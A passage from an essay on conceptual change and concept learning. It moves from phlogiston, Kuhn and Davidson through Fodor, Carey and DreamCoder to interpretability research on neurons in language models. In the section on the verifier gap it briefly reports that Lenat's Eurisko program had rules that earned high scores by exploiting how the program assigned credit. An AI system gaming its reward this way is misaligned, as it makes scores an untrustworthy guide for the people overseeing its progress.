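The German chemist Georg Stahl explained burning by a "principle", an ingredient that gave a body its qualities. He named it phlogiston, from the Greek for "burnt". According to EBSCO's summary of his theory, every substance contains some phlogiston and releases it into the air as it burns. Charcoal, which burns almost completely, had to contain a great deal of phlogiston, and copper very little. A metal heated in air crumbles to a powder, its *calx*, so chemists concluded that a metal was a calx combined with phlogiston.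 They could also explain why heating a calx with charcoal brings back the metal: the charcoal supplied the phlogiston.

The lecture slides *Chemical Revolution* reproduce a passage in which the English chemist Joseph Priestley describes how burning bodies and breathing animals load the air with phlogiston until it can no longer support burning or breathing. In 1774, he heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned with surprising vigour. He came to think that the gas was air with hardly any phlogiston in it, which could therefore absorb more phlogiston than usual from the candle, and he called it *dephlogisticated air*. Antoine Lavoisier, who had heard of the experiment from Priestley, decided that burning bodies take this gas out of the air rather than releasing anything into it. He later named the gas oxygen. For him, a calx was a metal combined with oxygen,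 so the metal was simpler than the calx.

The left column below lists sentences that a follower of Priestley might have written, and the middle column gives an attempted translation of each into modern terms.

| In Priestley's vocabulary | In modern vocabulary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A candle burns more brightly in dephlogisticated air than in common air. | A candle burns more brightly in oxygen than in ordinary air. | A good translation, and true |
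| The red calx of mercury gives off dephlogisticated air when heated. | Mercury oxide gives off oxygen when heated. | A good translation, and true |
| A candle in a closed jar goes out once the air holds all the phlogiston it can. | A candle in a closed jar goes out once the air has too little oxygen left. | The same event with a different explanation |
| Charcoal contains much phlogiston and copper little. | Charcoal burns almost completely and copper does not. | The evidence for the sentence, without its claim |
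| Dephlogisticated air is air without phlogiston. | Oxygen is air without … | No modern term to complete it |

Replacing "phlogiston" with "absence of oxygen" translates phlogiston theory into oxygen theory surprisingly well. "The burning body gives phlogiston to the air" becomes "the burning body takes oxygen from the air", and "a calx that gains phlogiston turns into a metal" becomes "a calx that loses oxygen turns into a metal". The substitution helps explain why Schurz and Votsis, in *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames*, find substantial continuities of structure between the two theories. It even makes sense of a notorious problem for phlogiston theory, which is that metals become heavier when they turn into calx, although they are supposed to be losing phlogiston. Priestley mostly held that phlogiston had no weight, but the French chemist Guyton de Morveau claimed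 that its weight was negative, as the weight of an absence of oxygen would be.

But the substitution does not work everywhere. Chemists also used phlogiston to explain why metals are so alike. They thought all metals shine because they contain phlogiston, but nobody believes that an absence of oxygen makes metals shine. Priestley at one time identified phlogiston with "inflammable air", now called hydrogen, which is not an absence of oxygen. A translator could choose a different phrase for each passage, but then a reader would no longer see that Priestley was talking about one thing throughout. When Kuhn says that translation fails, he means that there is no fixed manual for substituting one word for another. In a 1983 paper that Sankey quotes, he writes that "phlogiston", "principle" and "element" form a set that a learner has to acquire as a whole.

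The two sides also wanted different things from chemistry. In *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*, Boantza and Gal argue that phlogiston's late defenders had come to defend chemistry's concepts of substance and quality rather than a particular hypothesis about burning. They believed Lavoisier was destroying those concepts by reducing chemistry to weighing. They had thought it worth asking why metals resemble each other, and weighing could not answer that question.

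### Davidson's objection

If Kuhn needs modern English to tell his readers what Priestley thought, how different can Priestley's concepts have been? This is the suspicion behind Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, has no quarrel with modest cases of conceptual change, and his first example of one is simultaneity in relativity theory. He objects to the idea of a scheme so foreign that its users' thoughts have no counterpart in ours. His argument runs roughly as follows:

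1. Two conceptual schemes differ only if translation fails between the languages that express them.
2. If translation fails completely, we need some other reason to think that the foreigners are speaking a language at all.
3. The reason on offer is that their language either organises the world (or experience) or fits it.
4. Organising requires separate things to organise, and a language that picks out such things must be much like ours.
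5. Fitting all possible experience amounts to no more than being true.
6. We do not understand what it is for sentences to be true in a language apart from translating them into one we know.

We could therefore have no grounds for calling an activity a language if we could translate none of it, so we could have no evidence of a completely different conceptual scheme.

Davidson uses the example of a closet to support the fourth premise. One can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but someone told to organise the closet itself, without touching them, would not know what to do. The sixth premise rests on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for German, written in English, has to yield statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the last three words translate the German sentence.

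This sixth premise is the easiest to doubt. Suppose that visitors from another planet exchange signals and then build a bridge together. An observer might reasonably conclude that many of the signals were true long before translating any of them. Davidson would answer that speech involves finely detailed beliefs and intentions, which we could hardly attribute to the visitors without understanding their words. That seems right about any particular belief, but it is less clear that it rules out the general conclusion that they are talking.

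Davidson then turns to languages that translate only in part. In his example, a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl". The friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, since they look similar, or may use the word "yawl" differently. To work out what people mean, we have to assume that they are right about most things, a policy philosophers call *charity*. When a disagreement remains, Davidson holds that no principle or evidence can force us to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs. By this reasoning, nothing settles whether Priestley had a false belief about oxygen or a concept that modern chemists lack. Davidson also denies that everyone can be said to share one scheme, since he thinks this claim makes no sense if we cannot make sense of schemes differing.

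### Understanding without translating

The first half of Davidson's argument does not apply to the phlogiston example. Priestley and Lavoisier agreed about candles, glass jars and mercury, and the difficulty in translating between them was confined to a small group of words. Davidson allows that we can be clear about such breakdowns "when they are local enough", because the successful translation around them makes them intelligible. The second half does apply, but it concerns whether to call the difference between the two chemistries one of belief or of concept. Either way, someone who knows only modern chemistry cannot replace Priestley's words one by one with modern ones, and has something to learn before reading him.

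Kuhn bases his own reply on the difference between learning a language and translating it. He addresses the reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, but it answers Davidson too. Kuhn argues that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can come to understand anything that people can say in another. The speaker does this by learning the other language, which need not make translation possible. A historian learns "phlogiston" and "principle" as an eighteenth-century student did, by seeing what chemists applied them to, and can then teach them to others in modern English. In the same way, a book in English can teach someone to read music without translating any tunes. The learner becomes bilingual and has a reason to call the second language a language that does not depend on translating it. Kuhn adds that a bilingual person must keep the two vocabularies apart and always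 know which one is in use.

The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher proposed in 1978 that what a term refers to can vary from one use to the next. When Priestley reported that his chest felt unusually light for some time after he breathed dephlogisticated air, he was referring to the gas in his apparatus, which was oxygen, so his report could be true. But when he used the term to mean whatever remains of air after it loses its phlogiston, he was referring to nothing. A modern reader can therefore restate his sentences one at a time. Kuhn accepted that modern chemists can often say what Priestley was referring to, but denied that this was translation. He had written in 1976 that "Reference and translation are two problems, not one." Sankey's *Translation Failure Between Theories* describes an influential response to Kuhn, which holds that two theories can be compared if they refer to some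 of the same things, even if neither translates into the other.

Kitcher's method has a drawback when the question is what a thinker can discover. It sorts Priestley's sentences by what a modern chemist knows about oxygen, so Priestley could not have used it in 1775 to find out which of them later chemists would accept.

Kuhn's reply matters more here because it distinguishes what a vocabulary can express from what its users can understand. He held that some of Aristotle's statements are "simply ineffable" in the vocabulary of modern physics, which makes them inexpressible in the first section's sense. Yet Kuhn, who was trained in modern physics, came to understand them.

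### A model that has read many schemes

A language model trained on a broad collection of text learns from authors who classified the world in incompatible ways. The text may include Ptolemy's and Copernicus's accounts of the planets, Priestley's and Lavoisier's accounts of gases, and historians' explanations of each. The model's concepts therefore come from more than one paradigm, and anyone who describes it as trapped in the paradigm of its training data should specify which paradigm they mean. In this respect, the model is closer to Kuhn's bilingual historian than to a chemist of 1770, who had only one system to work with.

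This weakens the supplied-concepts argument less than it might seem, because all of these schemes came from people, so premises 1 and 2 still stand. A vintage model trained on text written up to 1904 would know of several scientific revolutions but not the one that began in 1905. It could combine ideas that no single author had held together, but Kuhn's warning about mixing vocabularies applies to it too. An argument that starts with Ptolemy's sense of "planet" and ends with Copernicus's may make no sense, even if every word in it is familiar.

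Training a model on an old text also doesn't guarantee that it learns to think in the text's terms. Most writing about phlogiston dates from after the theory was rejected and treats it as a mistake. The economic historian Julius Koschnick (2026) ran into this problem in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, a study of some 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Koschnick needed a language model to turn each title into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for titles with similar meanings. Koschnick warns that models trained on modern text place "phlogiston" and "ether" far from other scientific terms, although eighteenth-century authors treated them as legitimate science. Such models may also misrepresent "fire engine", which once meant a steam engine.

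Koschnick gives the misplacement of "phlogiston" as a reason for caution but reports no measurement of it. The indirect evidence is better. Koschnick took a model that other researchers had trained mostly on text from before 1800, trained it further on the titles and patents, and used it to score how innovative each patent was. A patent scored highly if it resembled later work in its field more than earlier work. For the years 1720 to 1800, these scores were much better at predicting which patents would attract citations than scores from models trained on modern text. For the first half of the nineteenth century, the modern models did slightly better. The period that most of a model's training text comes from therefore affects which ideas it treats as similar.

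A bias of this kind seems to be a limit set by habit. Because a large language model reads each word in context, several pages of Priestley might be enough to make it treat "phlogiston" as he did. Researchers can test whether it then reasons consistently in his vocabulary or reverts to modern chemistry.

Davidson's argument raises a case that is harder to test, in which a model uses a concept that belongs to none of the conceptual schemes in its training text. A researcher who accepts only what translates into familiar terms will mistake the output for noise. A historian following Kuhn would treat it like a baffling passage of Aristotle and use many examples to try to learn what the model applies the concept to.

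## Whether a learner can gain a concept it could not already express

Kuhn's historian learns "phlogiston" by seeing what eighteenth-century chemists applied it to. For more than thirty years, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept this way or any other. If he was right, premise 4 of the supplied-concepts argument (building from old concepts never yields a truly new one) is as much a problem for people as for machines.

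### Fodor's argument

*Fodor on Concepts* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language, explains the idea with an invented word, "miv". A learner sees a series of cards and gets a cookie for correctly picking out the miv ones. The learner might guess that miv cards are the red ones, find that some red cards earn nothing, and settle on "red and round". The cards help the learner choose between guesses, but the learner must already have the ideas of red and round.

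Fodor's general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Learning a concept means forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts it already has.
3. A *primitive*, which is a concept not defined from others, has no parts from which to assemble the right hypothesis.
4. The only hypothesis that would do therefore contains the primitive itself.

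A learner can test the right hypothesis about a primitive concept only if they already have that concept, so nobody can learn a primitive concept. People can still learn "miv", because it is made up of simpler concepts.

Fodor also held that most ordinary words express primitive concepts. "Bachelor" may mean "unmarried man", but attempts to define most other words have failed. He had once worked on a scheme for breaking meanings down into simpler features, but its entry for "cat" included "cat" as a feature. He concluded that people are born with nearly all the concepts that single words express, which would include the concept of a carburetor.

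Margolis and Laurence (2011) report in *Learning Matters* that Fodor went further in 2008, arguing that people cannot learn even a concept with parts, such as "green or triangular". His reason was that anyone who tests whether the concept applies to things that are green or triangular is already thinking of them as green or triangular. He also stopped insisting that concepts are innate, and suggested that people acquire them through biological processes that involve no reasoning.

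Margolis and Laurence answer the 2008 version with the example of a Scottish country dance called Maxwell's Rant. A dancer who missed the class watches the others and corrects her idea of the sequence until only one step is missing, which she then notices. She had all her evidence before she put the whole sequence together, so she did not need the finished concept to test it. Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, argues instead that Fodor wrongly assumes that anyone who entertains a hypothesis must already have had the ability to do so. A poor darts player can hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, a mind that generates hypotheses partly at random can arrive at one that it could not yet have produced at will.

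These replies show how someone could learn a new arrangement of familiar parts, which premise 4 already allows, but not how anyone could learn a primitive concept.

### Learning without a hypothesis

The psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first two steps of the argument. *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (Carey, 2014) describes how indigo buntings, birds that migrate by the stars, learn which way is north. They could hardly inherit a picture of the North Star, because the part of the sky that marks north shifts over a cycle of about 30,000 years. Instead, a nestling watches the sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. In planetarium experiments, nestlings that saw an artificial sky turn around a different point later steered by that point. A bunting never compares candidates for north, so it tests no hypothesis.

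People do something similar with kinds of animals. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time can form a concept that amounts to "the same kind of thing as that". They remember what the animal looked like, but they also expect something inside it to explain its looks, and would accept that an odd-looking animal was a kangaroo or that an animal that looked like a kangaroo was not. This concept has no definition in terms of older ones, since the person could revise any belief about kangaroos and still have the concept. Margolis and Laurence give much the same account of "zebra".

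Fodor replied that such a person acquires the concept without learning it. That distinction matters for his purposes, but a learner who can now think about kangaroos, and could not before, has gained a concept either way. Premise 4 could still be true, because the learner did not build the concept from old ones. The supplied-concepts argument therefore also depends on the assumption that combining old concepts is the only way to go beyond them.

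A text-only model learns from patterns in text rather than from encounters with things like kangaroos, and the algorithm that adjusts its weights does not use hypotheses stated in the model's vocabulary. Fodor's argument therefore cannot settle in advance whether training gives the model concepts that the writers of its training text lacked, and answering that question requires experiments.

### How children learn what "seven" means

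The bird and the kangaroo-watcher learn through mechanisms that evolved for that kind of learning. Carey's main example is exact number, a concept for which she thinks no such mechanism exists.

On her account, infants have two ways to represent quantity. They can estimate, which lets them tell a large group from a much larger one but not ten things from eleven. They can also track up to three individual things, using a separate mental symbol for each. By age two, children have begun to master words such as "a" and "some" and the difference between singular and plural. None of these abilities lets them represent exactly seven.

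American middle-class children can recite a list of number words, and point to things as they count, soon after their second birthday. They take another year and a half to two years to understand that counting gives the number of things. At first a child knows what "one" means and takes every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later the child works out "two", and then "three" and "four". A child who knows the meanings of number words only up to "three" cannot fetch five of something, however well the child recites the list.

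Children stop learning number words one at a time after "three" or "four". They learn the rest through a process Carey calls *Quinean bootstrapping*. Until then, the memorised list is a set of placeholders with no more meaning than "a, b, c, d". The child has separately connected the first few words with small groups held in memory, so that "two" applies to anything that matches a remembered pair item for item. The child then notices that counting three things ends on the word that already means three. This prompts the child to match the order of the words to the order of group sizes, so that each new word on the list goes with a group with one more thing. The child assumes that this holds for the rest of the list, which gives "seven" an exact meaning based on its place there.

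The philosopher Georges Rey objects that this is circular. He argues that an analogy between two structures requires both to exist already, and that nobody can notice that each number is one more than the last without already having the idea that generates the whole numbers. Carey accepts the first point, but says that the child spends those two years building the structures. To the second, she replies that the child only has to see that taking two things from three leaves one, which infants can do with small groups. The child's conclusion covers a list of about ten words, not the infinitely many numbers covered by the idea that every number has a successor.

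Rey also asks why the child does not draw some stranger conclusion, for example that the numbers start again after "five". Carey replies that any theory of learning has to explain why learners ignore such possibilities. She points to Alex, an African grey parrot who could label groups of one to six objects. His trainers taught him to say "seven" and "eight" when he saw the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7. Nobody had shown him seven objects and called them "seven". When he was first shown seven objects and asked how many there were, he said "sih-none", his version of "seven". He later got 11 of 12 questions right when asked to pick out the group of seven or eight. His training was also consistent with "seven" meaning twenty, so he had made the same sensible but unjustified inference as the child.

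Alex received no feedback on these answers, which counts against Fodor's claim that all learning consists of testing hypotheses. The result is weaker evidence that "seven" was a new primitive concept for him, because he might have built it from "six" and "one more".

The same doubt applies to children. In 2012, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer model that starts with 15 building blocks, including the concepts of one to four things, the order of the number words and some general logic. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it arrives at a rule that works for groups of up to ten. The model then calls a single thing "one". For a larger group, it sets one thing aside, works out the word for the rest, and gives the next word on the list. It goes through the same stages as a child in learning this. Carey thinks the number of hypotheses is unrealistic, and that it would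 grow enormously if the model had to start with everything else a three-year-old knows. But she concedes that nobody yet knows what logic infants are born with. If that logic turned out to be rich enough to define the whole numbers, she would "back away" from her claim that learning to count increases what children can express.

Carey's evidence is more informative about how children come to think about the number seven than about whether they could have defined it beforehand. Rey would say that they had the concept all along and only later became able to use it. Carey considers this claim empty, because in that sense everyone is born with the concept "quark".

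### What a definition adds

The dispute depends on what counts as increasing *expressive power*. Carey and Rey both take a thinker's expressive power to be the set of concepts it could define from its primitives, using whatever means it has of combining them.

A defined concept adds nothing to this set. A prime number, for example, is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. This definition can replace the word "prime" wherever the word appears. "There are infinitely many primes" becomes a clumsier sentence about whole numbers and division, with the same meaning. The same substitution works in every line of a proof, so mathematicians could state and prove everything they know about primes without having a word for them.

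Replacing new concepts with their definitions can quickly make a thought much longer. Suppose a learner builds ten concepts in sequence, defining the first by using an existing concept twice and each later one by using the previous concept twice. Fully expanded, the tenth definition contains 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, copies of the existing concept. The old vocabulary can therefore express a thought that is short in the new one, but the result may be far too long for anyone to follow.

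Einstein's definition of synchronous clocks is a problem for premise 4 on either reading of "truly new". Physicists in 1904 already had all the concepts the definition uses. If "truly new" means "impossible to define from old concepts", the definition was not truly new, and premise 4 gives no reason why a model trained on the 1904 library could not write it. If the phrase means what a historian of physics would mean by it, the definition was truly new and premise 4 is false. Kuhn would add that physicists also had to give up absolute simultaneity, and that learning a definition does not by itself make anyone do that. But difficulty in giving up an old concept is different from being unable to express a new one.

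### When a new unit pays for itself

If definitions add no expressive power, it may seem strange that mathematicians bother with them. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, explain their value by measuring descriptions in bits. One bit settles one choice between two options, so a description of 50 bits picks out one possibility among 2<sup>50</sup>. Cao and Yang give two conditions for a useful new unit. (They call it a primitive even if it has a definition in the old vocabulary.)

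The first condition is that the unit repays its cost over a family of tasks:

L(π) + Σ L<sub>new</sub>(f) < Σ L<sub>old</sub>(f)

Here L(π) is the length of the unit's definition. The sums add the lengths of the shortest solutions to all the tasks f, with the new unit on the left and without it on the right. Suppose each task has a 50-bit solution, and a new unit takes 40 bits to define but shortens each solution to 35 bits.

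| Number of tasks | Total without the unit | Total with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 bits | 40 + 70 = 110 bits |
| 3 | 150 bits | 40 + 105 = 145 bits |
| 6 | 300 bits | 40 + 210 = 250 bits |

The unit saves 15 bits per task, so it is a waste for two tasks and worthwhile for three or more.

The second condition is that the unit brings some tasks within the search budget. Suppose that a computer searches blindly, tries a million candidates a second and must stop after about 2<sup>40</sup> of them, which takes nearly 13 days. Trying all 2<sup>50</sup> candidates of 50 bits would take about 36 years. With the new unit there are only 2<sup>35</sup> candidates, and the computer can try them all in under ten hours. Each solution was expressible from the start, but the unit is what puts it within reach. (Cao and Yang count any solution beyond the budget as infinitely long, which would make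 the first condition trivial in this example, so the table uses ordinary lengths.)

These calculations leave out the work of finding the unit. A computer that guessed the unit's 40-bit definition blindly, and searched for a 35-bit solution with each guess, would have 2<sup>75</sup> combinations to search, which would take more than a billion years at the same speed. For any single task, it would be much quicker to search for the 50-bit solution directly. New units are useful to a learner only if it has a better way to find them.

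### DreamCoder

One way to gain a new concept is to solve easier tasks first and look for what the solutions have in common. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this with computer programs. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, most of them given as example inputs with the correct outputs. It then repeats three phases.

In the *wake* phase, it searches for a program that solves each task. It ranks a program ρ for a task x by

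P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L),

where L is its current library of operations. For tasks with fixed answers, the first factor is 1 if the program gives the right outputs and 0 if it does not. The second is larger for programs that are short when written with the library.

In the *abstraction* phase, DreamCoder looks for fragments that several solutions share and adds the most useful ones to the library. It chooses fragments that minimize the combined length of the library and all the solutions, the same trade-off as in the table above. Shared fragments are often hidden. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number may look different when written in basic operations. DreamCoder therefore rewrites each program in many equivalent ways, about 10<sup>14</sup> in this example, and stores them compactly so that the process takes minutes instead of centuries. It finds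 that both programs go through a list and do something to each item. Programmers call this operation *map*, and DreamCoder adds it to the library as a single step.

In the *dreaming* phase, it writes random programs with the enlarged library, turns them into practice problems and solves those. A neural network trains on these problems and on the real ones solved so far, and learns to guess which operations a new problem needs. The difficulty of a search is roughly the number of likely options at each step, raised to the power of the number of steps. New operations reduce the number of steps but add options at each one, and the network offsets this drawback by ruling out most of the options.

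DreamCoder builds new library operations from earlier ones. In one run, it learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, used that to find the *n*th largest, and used that to sort lists. Its sorting program makes five calls to library operations, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program needs 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for that version would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years.

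The gains were also large on tasks that DreamCoder had not trained on. Given ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and some general operations on lists, and received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. It first built operations on vectors, then a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it used for both Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law of electric force.

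Everything in DreamCoder's library can be defined using the operations it started with, so it never gains expressive power in the strict sense. This hardly matters for programs, because a system that starts with even a small programming language can already express, in principle, every procedure a computer can carry out. The same is true of a language model that can write code, at least for concepts that amount to procedures.

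DreamCoder's reliance on human help is a more serious limit. People choose its tasks and provide the correct answers. Its physics data came from laws on students' revision sheets, so people had already decided which quantities to measure and which belonged together. Those decisions may be most of the work in a real discovery. Some tasks must also be easy enough for DreamCoder to solve at the start, because otherwise it has no solutions to compare. It works on one subject at a time, and only where precise programs describe the solutions well. It can also be slow. In one experiment, it took about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors, to work out the standard operations of modern list programming from a handful of operations dating from 1959.

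### Adding a direction

In terms of Heninger's comparison with arrows on a sheet of paper, DreamCoder finds shorter routes across the sheet. Amornbunchornvej (2025) asks, in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, when a learner should add an arrow that points off the sheet.

In this model, a learner's concepts are directions in a space, and its experiences are points in a larger space. Whatever part of an experience the existing directions cannot reproduce is left over as a *residual*. The learner tries to keep the following total small:

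sum of the squared residuals + λ × number of directions

λ is the penalty for each direction. Suppose a learner has only a horizontal direction and meets the points (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals are the vertical parts, 4 and 2, whose squares sum to 20. A vertical direction would remove them, so the learner should add it if λ is below 20. Adding a direction in which nothing is left over would add the penalty without reducing the error, so new concepts have to come from what the old ones fail to capture.

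This is a clear case of growth beyond a span, but only because the experiences had a vertical part from the beginning. The learner must be able to register something that it cannot yet describe. Oddly, the model also allows a learner to justify a new direction by imagining an experience again, even though it learns nothing new by doing so. With λ at 10, a single experience with a residual of 2 does not justify a new direction, because the squared residual is only 4. If the learner imagines the same experience twice more, the total rises to 12, which is enough to justify the direction.

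Einstein's puzzle about the magnet and the wire does not fit easily either, because Maxwell's theory predicted the current correctly and so left no residual of this sort. A measure that counts the length of explanations, such as Cao and Yang's, comes closer to capturing Einstein's complaint that one effect had two explanations. Amornbunchornvej does not claim that language models or people actually learn this way.

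### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang think two gaps separate current AI from systems that could innovate without limit. One is the *vocabulary gap*, the difficulty of inventing new units and keeping them for later use, instead of recombining units that came from elsewhere. They sort systems into four levels. Ordinary language-model assistants are on the lowest level, and programs that keep improving their answers against a fixed score are on the second. DreamCoder is on the third because it invents units, but only within a narrow domain and for tasks that people supply. Cao and Yang consider the top level empty.

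To illustrate the gap, they imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model that has never seen any mathematics. They ask whether it would come up with the concept of number by itself and keep it for future use. "No current system does this," they write, but they report no experiment that tested it.

Very few people would pass this test. The children in Carey's studies learned a list of number words from adults and still needed about two years to understand it. Carey also cites research on deaf people who grew up in societies that count but had no access to a list of number words. Like the Pirahã, they showed no sign of exact concepts for larger numbers. Societies developed these concepts over many generations, so a single model looking at a few scenes is a poor comparison.

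The claim also depends on what "unaided" means. Language models that write software routinely define new functions, and a function saved in a shared library can meet both of Cao and Yang's conditions if enough later programs use it. Cao and Yang could answer that a person still chose the project and the tests, which would put such a model on the same level as DreamCoder. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns who sets the tasks, and a model that can't choose its own tasks could still be able to form concepts. *Creativity Beyond the Manifold*, a forum post that makes a similar claim about language models, concedes that their recent discoveries in mathematics challenge the strongest version of that claim. Those discoveries are a better test than the apples and chairs, provided that someone checks whether they contain new concepts.

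The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging which new units are worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but takes a long time to apply, as when a drug needs years of trials. Judging is harder when a concept's value lies in questions that nobody can ask yet. Cao and Yang's example is entropy, whose value did not come from improving scores on problems that physicists had already set.

The 40-bit unit shows how this can happen even in a simple calculation. If a learner has encountered only two of the six tasks, the unit makes its descriptions longer, so the learner discards it. It would need to know about the other four tasks to see that this is a mistake, but it might never attempt some of them without the unit.

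Letting a system set its own standards causes other problems. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, including the rules for deciding what was worth pursuing. Some of the rules earned high scores by exploiting the way the program assigned credit. Lenat's earlier program AM had seemed to invent many mathematical concepts by making small changes to short programs. He later acknowledged that much of this success came from the programming language, in which random changes often produced something mathematically meaningful. Cao and Yang therefore want a practical test of whether a new concept is useful, such as removing it and seeing whether the system gets worse at its tasks. They also suggest keeping some apparently useless concepts for longer, as happens in science when many researchers follow their own curiosity.

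## Concepts inside a language model that have no word

Text can contain patterns that its authors never noticed. This counts against premise 2 of the supplied-concepts argument, which is that the training text contains only concepts its authors had. Suppose a thousand grocers in different towns keep diaries that record the weather and the price of onions. Together, the diaries might show that onions get more expensive about three weeks after heavy rain. Each grocer has seen only a few such rises in one town and may have no idea that they follow the rain, but someone who reads all the diaries can find the pattern.

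For the supplied-concepts argument to work, premise 2 must mean that a text can teach only concepts its authors already had. The diaries are a counterexample, unless someone replies that the pattern consists of rain, weeks and prices, and that every grocer had concepts of those. Anyone who replies this way has abandoned premise 2 and is relying on premise 4, which is about building from old concepts.

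### How a feature forms without a name

A language model trained on these diaries has to assign probabilities to "dear" and "cheap" after "onions are". At first it can do no better than predict how often each word follows on average. If its hidden state contains a little information about rain three weeks earlier, the weights that pass this information on will slightly improve the prediction, and the training algorithm will strengthen them. After many such adjustments, the model may have a feature that responds to rain about three weeks earlier. This doesn't require anyone to have a word for the pattern, because the algorithm strengthens whatever improves the predictions.

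In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata describes how one *neuron* (a unit inside a layer that outputs a single number for each token) changed during training. It responded to the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". English has no word for what these three have in common, though it is easy to see how the neuron got from one to the next. Cammarata calls this kind of growth *recursive generalization* and compares it to a branch putting out smaller branches.

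### More features than dimensions

A hidden state is a list of fixed length, often several thousand numbers. A feature can be a single number in that list, but it can also be a direction in the space of all possible lists. Because directions can overlap, a model can represent more features than the list has numbers, which researchers call *superposition*. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* credits a group at Anthropic with showing in 2022 that this is a natural way for a network to represent so many features.

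Suppose a model's hidden state has only two numbers, so that it is a point on a sheet of paper. The model could still have three features, such as French, law and cookery, with directions drawn as arrows of length 1 from the centre, 120 degrees apart. The model represents a text by adding up the arrows that apply. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the resulting point lies along that feature's arrow.

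| Text | French reading | Law reading | Cookery reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter in French | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A French cookbook | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| A French law on cookery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model ignores negative readings, it identifies the letter's feature correctly. It also identifies the cookbook's two features, but reads each at half strength. For the law on cookery, the three arrows cancel, so the model detects none of the features. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. Language usually meets this condition because most texts cover only a few subjects.

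Interference is much milder in a realistic hidden state. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically produce a reading of about 1/64 on each other, and the space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones. In terms of Heninger's comparison, the third arrow on the sheet adds nothing to the span but still carries a third concept, so we can't tell how many concepts a model can have from its number of dimensions.

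### What single neurons respond to

Superposition would explain why some neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that they could not study neurons directly and would have to separate the features first.

Cammarata, who helped find the early examples and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread them. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Language models look more orderly than they used to as well. In a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, researchers in 2023 could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by their most generous measure. For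 the newer model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (The estimate counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately.)

These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against taking any single score too seriously.

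Anthropic published a more controlled result in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

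In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others also tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them in English. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely has anything to do with a given neuron. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its output with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The descriptions worked best where the neuron responded strongly.

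Other researchers doubt that this makes whole models easy to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The number of neurons is also a problem. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs at each step and make the model's predictions only slightly worse. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear description, explaining one prediction by a large model may take a very long list of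 descriptions.

The neuron studies are evidence that language models don't have many unnamed concepts. If most neurons fit a short English description, most of what they respond to is something English speakers can already talk about, such as the *Titanic* or Colorado. But the methods favour such findings. Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's contribution with a tool that outputs words from the model's vocabulary, so a contribution with no matching word could appear only as a set of loosely related words. An unnamed concept could also be a pattern across many neurons, even if each neuron on its own fits an ordinary description.

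### Features that resist a label

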